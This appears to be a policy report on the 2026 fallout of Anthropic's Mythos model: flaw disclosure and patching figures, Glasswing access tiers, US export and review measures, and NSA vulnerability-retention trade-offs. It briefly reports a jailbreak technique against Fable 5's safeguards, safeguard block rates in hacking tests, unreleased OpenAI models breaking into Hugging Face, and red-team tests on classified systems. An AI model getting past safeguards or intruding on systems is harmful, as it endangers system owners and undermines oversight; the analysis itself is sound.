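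Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Large vendors normally publish a flaw when they have a fix ready, so these public records are good outside evidence that they were fixing many more than before. OpenAI's Daybreak programme may account for some of the increase.

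Progress in open-source software is easier to follow but much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the May totals for reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated. The counts cover all severities and include findings by other Claude models.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
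| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported by May. Anthropic said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that already have patches, so it leaves out the slow cases.

The table allows a rough estimate of the real patching time. In May, 1,499 of the reported flaws had no known patch. Even if every later patch fixed one of those, 967 would still have been open on 2 November, 164 days later. At that rate, maintainers need about 260 days to patch half of the flaws still open. In the worked example, this would leave 9,400 flaws open on day 24 and 6,200 on day 180. A six-month lead at this rate would therefore get only slightly more flaws patched than a 24-day lead at the 45-day rate.

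The true pace may be faster than that, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some of the reports were wrong. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them, as it does when maintainers ask for all its findings. Still, companies with paid engineers move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which Anthropic says is because they were repairing their own code. A head start is therefore worth far more to a large company than to a volunteer project, even when both get the same model on the same day.

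### Sceptics and overloaded maintainers

The low number of repairs made some experts suspicious. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and objected that almost nothing was patched while Anthropic withheld the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws was normal practice, and Anthropic pointed out in May that most reports were still within the 90-day window. By late August that window had passed for everything Anthropic had reported in May, but most of those flaws still had no known patch in November.

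VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the harshest count, with 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. Both figures are Anthropic's, but the comparison is misleading. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 findings are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released repairs for 629. Neither the 217 nor the 629 includes what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Most of the 37,966 are also unverified candidates that no maintainer has seen yet. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its own products.

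VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the count would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

More troubling, the ledger's count of duplicate findings rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping. But if VulnCheck is right, other people were rediscovering the flaws with their own tools while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue, and attackers could have been doing the same.

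The candidates are mostly waiting for human attention. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported just 1,862 findings after this review and another 3,225 without it. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

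This shifts verification to maintainers, who have the least time for it. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 34 of them were public by early November, and of those curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine. Maintainers can infer little about such a batch from the 94.2% figure, because it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and counts as correct both duplicates and bugs that maintainers see no need to fix. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

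### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested how fast the world can patch. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the researchers who found them used models from OpenAI and Google. The discovery therefore came from outside Glasswing, at a time when several companies sold capable models.

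Defenders had already wasted a two-year head start. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, found one of the flaws in 2024 but stalled over the repair. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) says the bugs known in 2024 were worrying but stayed in place because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks. Somebody had found the bug in 2024, so the failure was in verification and patching. Other projects will also have old bugs that they judged harmless when attacks were harder to write.

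PHP's developers planned to release the patches on Thursday 22 October, but news of the flaws leaked two days earlier. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, leaked screenshots of an attack tool and a security firm's public confirmation that the flaws were real. The developers brought the release forward to 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches appeared. The timing of the mass activity fits attackers learning from the patches, though the leaked material could also explain it.

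Operators had trouble installing the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. Many servers ran outdated versions. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the practical details, including which temporary setting would help.

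The first week went better than many people feared. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and by 30 October Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of website break-ins. But on 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a new attack combining several flaws was doing heavy damage to servers.

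The PHP flaws were so severe, and the leak so public, that administrators around the world dropped other work to install one update. They cannot do that for thousands of flaws a month. Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found will be patched with the usual delay, so the worked example describes them better than the PHP emergency does.

### Does staged access favour insiders?

The Glasswing partners, which Anthropic chose, could use their early access to a scarce model for their own benefit as well as to repair shared software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for instance, sell security products in competition with companies that had to wait for access. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which protected only its own customer.

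The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restricted access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and American agencies. It also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from patching and stronger defences. It notes that the US government proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million while tightening control over models. The Stimson Center expects open models to match Mythos soon anyway, and would rather use the time until then to make systems harder to attack.

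Anthropic replies that its choice of partners benefits people outside the programme. It estimates that a major attack on any one of most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner repairs its software, its users benefit even without access to the model. Opening the model to everyone at once would also have given it to attackers before anyone had repaired their software.

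That reply is convincing for the first weeks but becomes less so with time. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos. But the public benefits from a partner's access only as fast as the partner fixes shared software, while the partner keeps any private advantage for as long as others have to wait. Once a rival sells a similar model, waiting organisations can get much of the same help elsewhere. By June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

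On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single list with three levels of access. The Defense level covers work such as responding to break-ins. Open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for it. The Red Team level adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. In a test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 at the Defense level and none at the Red Team level. Users with neither level could not get past the first request on any task. If these results hold up in practice, Anthropic can admit many more defenders without giving each of them a complete hacking tool.

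The third level, Specialized, has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing members move into it automatically, so the organisations that Anthropic chose in the spring keep their advantage. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Under the October rules, Anthropic and the US government jointly vet Specialized members.

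## How does the developer's own government respond?

A government whose companies produce a capability jump has two conflicting aims. It wants its own agencies and industries to use the model, and they benefit most if the developer sells it widely and keeps improving it. It also wants to keep the model from foreign states and criminals, which means limiting the customers and foreign staff the developer relies on. Both aims appear in the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) promises light regulation and rapid use of the best technology, but also protection from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

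The table lists the main American measures of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Two supply-chain laws | No |
| 2 June | Executive order on testing and early access | The president's general authority, with no specific statute for reviewing models | Yes, on paper |
| 12 June | Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | No |
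| 26 June | Request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | None cited | Yes, at some risk |
| 14 July | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | The June order | Yes |
| 17 July (press report) | White House approval of partner lists | None cited, though the June order mentions joint selection | Disputed |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before the company announced Mythos Preview. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and in February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required the military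 to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them for government contracts.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

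The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that updates and monitors its models has much the same ability, and needs it to cut off misuse. The ruling therefore gives the government a strong bargaining position against other suppliers that want to attach conditions. But the government also wanted Anthropic's models, and the NSA reportedly used Mythos Preview despite the designation.

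### The June executive order

Before June, the government tested new models by agreement with their developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

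Concern about Mythos then led the White House to plan something more formal. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that an early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to create

- a classified test of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the NSA's director can designate a "covered frontier model"
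- a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to such models
- a way for developers and officials to choose together the "trusted partners" that get access next.

The order's text counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, though most press accounts describe them as the period before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, the public would wait up to 60 days. When every American developer waits equally long, their ranking doesn't change, but the public gets each model later and foreign rivals have more time to release an equally capable one. Moonshot took about four months to match Mythos 5, so a 60-day wait would use up about half of a lead that long.

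Trump explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the lasting processes it sets up, including the NSA's classified tests.

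The order also moved testing away from CAISI, a civilian office that published some of its results. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published a joint assessment with Britain of China's Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either was short or did not cover foreign models. The government may learn from classified tests how far ahead a developer is, but rival developers don't get the reassurance about each other's conduct that they need in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

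### The export directive and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and almost two months before the framework was due, so it had no finished federal procedure to follow. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

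A technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the directive. A US company had told senior officials about it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which does not name the company. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and could get similar help from other public models, including GPT-5.5. If that is right, the directive did little to hinder attackers, who could switch to GPT-5.5, while legitimate users lost the model overnight.

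On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from its directive's restrictions on Mythos 5. It ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The approved partners had waited two weeks for permission, and Fable 5's users had waited 18 days for the directive to end.

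The legal argument for the directive was weak. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code. Commerce had treated comparable cloud services as outside export law in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners from every country.

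Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory needs only access to a model to distill it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners doesn't cover that version. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese companies have distilled American models on a huge scale. Even so, it's hard to see how the risk that a few laboratories will copy a model justifies barring a Canadian office worker from using it.

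Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive a week later. It could still send a similar letter to another developer, and that possibility affects how companies treat formally voluntary requests.

OpenAI received such a request within two weeks of the directive. It had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but that day offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI made the general release on 9 July, after the administration agreed. The 13-day delay was nearly as long as Mythos 5's approved partners had waited under a compulsory order.

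### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found by AI, ranks them and removes duplicated effort. It then sends selected reports to an older platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where finders and software makers coordinate repairs. Gold Eagle targets the right bottleneck, which is verifying and patching the flaws that AI has already found.

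Gold Eagle is the most voluntary of the measures, since no company has to join or report a flaw. Persuading companies to take part is difficult because a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous if it leaks and embarrassing if a regulator reads it. A 2015 law can protect companies that share such information from lawsuits and public-records requests, but when Gold Eagle opened, that law was due to expire eleven weeks later, on 30 September. By late July, the White House had not issued guidance on how officials would rank flaws or keep submissions confidential.

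Control over who uses the models is harder to call voluntary. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House replied that participation is voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*), and the June order only invited developers to "collaborate" with officials in choosing partners. But Altman's remark to staff and the exemptions for Mythos 5 fit CNBC's account. Since October, Anthropic and the government have also jointly vetted users of Anthropic's least restricted models.

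A government list could fill some of the gaps in a company's list. The June order directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Operators like these had mostly missed Glasswing's first round. Developers also have less commercial reason to seek them out, because they are poor customers.

### What became of the August framework

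Officials finished the early-access framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August but declined to publish it. The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework, which officials chose to keep secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

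The contents are known mainly from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model must be closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but that "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" had no clear definition. Officials from several agencies would review a covered model for 30 days in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.

Open models are exempt from review, although the June order made no such exception. The exemption protects the smaller American companies that build on open models, and the government could hardly expect Chinese developers to submit theirs anyway. But it also means that a developer just behind the frontier could avoid review by publishing its model's parameters, and no government can recall a model released that way. The threat of a Commerce letter might deter an American company from doing this, but it would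 not deter a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

Employees would also have limited access to a model during its review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. Limiting their access would address a danger, since one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. It would also deprive the developer of its best research tool for a month. But officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for launch, so staff could have been using a model for months before the restriction began.

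### Is it really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June directive was an implicit threat to every later developer. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao's (2026) article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" in which a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a security risk. On the right, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

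The Center for American Progress goes further and says the administration is punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. The export directive is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic could not have refused to join a framework that did not yet exist. A reported hole in Fable's safeguards could also explain the directive, and hostility towards Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute may have played a part. For OpenAI and Google, the motive matters less than the fact that Commerce could take a rival's best product off the market in an evening.

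A frontier developer can legally refuse, but it takes a large risk if it does. The pressure is much weaker on a hospital deciding whether to join Gold Eagle, and there is almost none on a foreign laboratory. A source told Axios that the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### What developers learn from this

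Suppose a full review would cost a developer 30 days of sales and remove the risk of a shutdown, while releasing at once carries a 20% chance of one. Waiting for review is worthwhile only if a shutdown would cost more than 150 days of sales, because 20% of 150 is 30. The Fable shutdown lasted 18 days, so lost sales alone would not persuade the developer to wait. It would also have to fear a longer ban, customers who never return, or investors losing confidence just before a share sale. The review cost and shutdown risk are invented, but the example suggests that the threat of a shutdown works mainly because nobody knows how bad the next intervention would be.

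Unpredictability, however, weakens the reward for safety work. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer 150 days of sales. Under a published standard, better safeguards might cut the risk of a shutdown from 20% to 5%, saving 22.5 days of sales on average. If the developer has to guess what officials will object to, the same safeguards might cut the risk only to 18%, saving 3 days. It then gains more from investing in its relations with the White House than in safeguards. A statutory process can be just as strict on average without this problem, provided developers know the standard in advance and can appeal.

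Developers might also disclose less if they expect warnings to bring restrictions. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos that "eventually a government takes you at your word". This would add to the fear in Ding's model that a warning will spur a company's rivals. The evidence so far suggests that developers have not gone quiet. OpenAI still warned the public about Astra in September, well after the directive, and had also begun showing its plans to the government before release. Developers probably tell officials more than they used to, while less of what officials learn reaches the public.

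If one jailbreak report can get a product pulled from the market, a company gains by finding jailbreaks in a rival's model and taking them to officials first. Such reports can be useful, because rivals are skilled and motivated testers. But officials then need to check whether the same technique works on other companies' models, as Anthropic believed it did in June.

There is little sign that the order made developers release sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the framework was ready, but it must have been preparing the launch well before Trump signed the order. A fixed review window could encourage haste in future, because a developer that expects to wait 30 days may submit its model before finishing its safeguards and improve them during the wait. Asking for launch-ready models discourages this, but means more of the 30 days is pure delay.

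The companies most affected by the rules helped write them. They got the review window shortened from the 90 days in the draft, and three of them saw a version of the framework that smaller rivals still cannot read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, even though open models do not go through the review. Banks and government contractors could plausibly have that preference, but other customers may care more about a low price.

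Moving abroad would not help an established American developer much. Export law covers sending the model out of the country, and the June directive shut out foreign staff, among others. Individual researchers can leave more easily. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the directive would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. The consultancy Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Both predictions date from June, and the 18-day interruption was too short to test either prediction well.

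### Who should control access?

One advantage of government control is that officials may know which hospitals, banks or foreign agencies are under attack, while a developer knows mainly its own customers. A government can also slow every domestic developer at once, which no company can do alone. The Center for American Progress accepts that some administration might have had good reason to restrict Mythos, but objects to secret and unlimited discretion. It imagines a White House that gives an advanced model to one political party before an election and withholds it from the other, or delays one company's release to favour a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nothing like this is known to have happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it under an unpublished framework.

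Company control is faster. Anthropic set up Glasswing without waiting for a law, and partners were repairing software weeks before the public knew about the programme. The free-market James Madison Institute argued in May that developers could give CAISI a few weeks to review any model with materially new abilities, without new legislation. It warned that later administrations would use a regulatory choke point as a political tool. This case was stronger in May than it is now. It depends on developers continuing to cooperate when review costs them sales, and on their choosing partners for public benefit when some are also valuable customers.

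According to Gao, the large developers disagree about what should replace the current system. OpenAI wants one federal standard instead of separate state laws. Anthropic favours mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models. Each position suits the company that holds it. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, and Anthropic would have had a hearing in June under the kind of process it recommends.

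Independent oversight would take the decision away from both the developer and the White House. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would put a civilian agency in charge. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer given an emergency order could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Eighteen days of a single violation would cost at most $180 million, which is small for a company valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was in June, so the criminal penalty is the more serious deterrent.

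Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or stop them. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

A statute takes years to pass and a lead lasts months, which is the usual objection to legislating. That is a good reason to give officials a temporary emergency power, but not to leave the power undefined. A hearing after an emergency order would have forced Commerce to explain within days why it had restricted Fable and not GPT-5.5, although it would not have prevented Fable's shutdown on 12 June.

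The FRONTIER Act would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would leave one gap. Commerce justified the June directive on different grounds, the danger of use by foreign military intelligence, and a future administration could argue that export law still covered such a case. Closing the gap would mean changing export law too, and Congress may be reluctant to limit a power it also wants the government to use against China.

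## What changes for intelligence and security services?

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and also protects the American government's most sensitive ones. These jobs conflict when its staff find a flaw in software that both Americans and foreign targets use, because asking the maker to fix it means losing it as a way to spy. Britain's GCHQ also does both jobs, while France and Germany give them to separate agencies.

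When an agency keeps a software flaw secret so it can spy, others can steal its attack code and use it. The NSA spied through a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, until someone stole its code. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code a month later. Many users still had not installed the patch in May, when hackers built the code into WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments linked the hackers to North Korea.

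### How the United States decides

American agencies make the choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose current charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process has four steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. It recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
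2. Other agencies have five working days to declare an interest and to agree or object.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a board of ten departments and agencies, which meets monthly and can decide by majority vote. Commerce and the Treasury sit on it alongside the CIA and the Pentagon.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw, it looks at the case again within a year.

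The members weigh the intelligence they expect to collect from a flaw against how many people use the affected product, how easily an attacker could find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. The exemption is large, because an agency that bought a flaw from a contractor or got it from an ally may have promised not to pass it on.

The NSA stated in 2015 that it had disclosed over 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The government's first public count, for 2023, was 39 disclosures. Mythos Preview listed hundreds of times as many possible flaws in open-source software within a few months. If an agency searched on that scale, a board that meets monthly could not debate each result, and officials would need a default rule for whole classes of software.

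### What rediscovery does to a secret flaw

A strong AI model shortens the time an agency can keep a software flaw secret, because others with similar models may soon find it too. It also makes finding a replacement easier, so the agency gives up less by disclosing the flaw. But volunteer projects can take many months to patch the flaws reported to them, and until they do, more people know about each flaw while it can still be exploited.

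Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret flaw yields intelligence worth 1 a month until someone else finds it. Half of the possible finders would report it to the maker, and the other half are hostile and would do damage worth 30 before the maker fixed it. If the monthly chance of rediscovery is *q*, the flaw stays secret for 1/*q* months on average, so keeping it is worth 1/*q* − 15, compared with 0 for disclosing it at once.

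| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Still secret after a year | Average useful life | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 100 months | +85 |
| 5% | 54% | 20 months | +5 |
| 10% | 28% | 10 months | −5 |
| 25% | 3% | 4 months | −11 |

In this example, the agency should disclose the flaw once the monthly chance of somebody else finding it passes about 6.7%. The expected damage is the same in every row because somebody always finds the flaw eventually. A higher chance only shortens the time the agency has to use it.

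Research from before the recent models puts the real rate near the top row. Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied about 200 secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of such a stock in a year, or about 0.5% a month. Also in 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public bug reports to estimate a rate of 15% to 20% a year, or under 2% a month. The rate is probably higher now, and the growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger is some evidence of this. The VEP's yearly review is suited to slow rediscovery. At 10% a month, other people would find 72% of the kept flaws before the next review.

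### Disclose more, or use the stock sooner?

A shorter life for software flaws can also push a service towards attacking, because it has a reason to use flaws that it expects rivals and software makers to find within a year. Suppose using a flaw on an ordinary target today is worth 4, while keeping it for a crisis a year from now would be worth 10 if nobody else had found it by then. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a month, waiting is worth 8.9 on average, so the service should wait. At 10% a month, waiting is worth only 2.8, so it should use the flaw now.

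Whether a service discloses a software flaw or keeps it depends mostly on who else runs the software. If the flaw is in Windows or in the code behind American banks, faster rediscovery by others raises the danger at home, which favours disclosure. A flaw in a system that only a foreign military uses poses almost no danger at home, so the service can keep it and may as well use it early. The NSA has long applied a test it calls "nobody but us", keeping flaws that it believes no other state has the skill or computing power to exploit. Fewer flaws pass that test once several companies sell capable models and Chinese developers follow within months.

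Outsiders cannot observe these decisions directly, but they could get some indication from the government's yearly count of disclosures and from the number of zero-days that security companies catch attackers using. If services were using their stockpiled zero-days early, the number caught in use should rise, although criminals with AI would also raise it.

### The NSA and Mythos

The public knows little about how the NSA uses Anthropic's model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said its use had spread more widely within the Defense Department. Neither could explain what the NSA did with it. Other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems, and the NSA has good reason to do the same. But it would be odd if an agency that attacks foreign networks had tried the model only on its own.

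On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Rudd leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner made the remark at a hearing while arguing for compulsory testing of models before release. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that it was a hearing of his own committee.

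Senator Warner was describing a test in which the government's own red teams, staff who simulate attacks, reportedly used Mythos as a tool. Social media users misreported his remark as saying that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who quoted the remark in The Economist, later wrote that readers should not take it literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat.

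Press accounts differ on how much officials have confirmed. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which draws on the Associated Press, says the NSA confirmed a controlled exercise and that officials said Mythos had found flaws quickly but not exploited them. Finding flaws is a much weaker result than breaking into the systems, because an attacker who has found a flaw still has to get through it, avoid the alarms and reach something worth stealing.

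Warner's statement is on the record, but the result is second-hand and nobody has published the test conditions. Classified networks are generally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably started with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain. A human team with the same access might have found the same flaws in weeks, as Warner's own comparison suggests. Even this weaker version of the result matters when an agency chooses between keeping flaws secret and disclosing them, because an agency whose own systems contain so many has a lot to gain from repairs.

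### Weak points in encryption

A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is more valuable to a spy agency than a software flaw, and more dangerous to publish before people have stopped using the affected algorithm. Every product that relies on the algorithm has to move to another one, which takes years. An agency that breaks the algorithm can also read encrypted messages it recorded earlier, whatever their owners have installed since.

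In 2026 AI models found such weaknesses. Most public information about the government's reaction comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story with two sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the earlier talks, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays stories from several newspapers.

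| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | AI companies and officials discuss encryption in private | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| Mid-November | OpenAI's research chief tells staff to stop using AI on mathematics that could break encryption | Press report |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Two unnamed sources |
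| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on lattices, the mathematics behind newer encryption | Anthropic |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other federal bodies warn of discoveries affecting encryption in use | The agencies |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked for the pauses | Unnamed sources |
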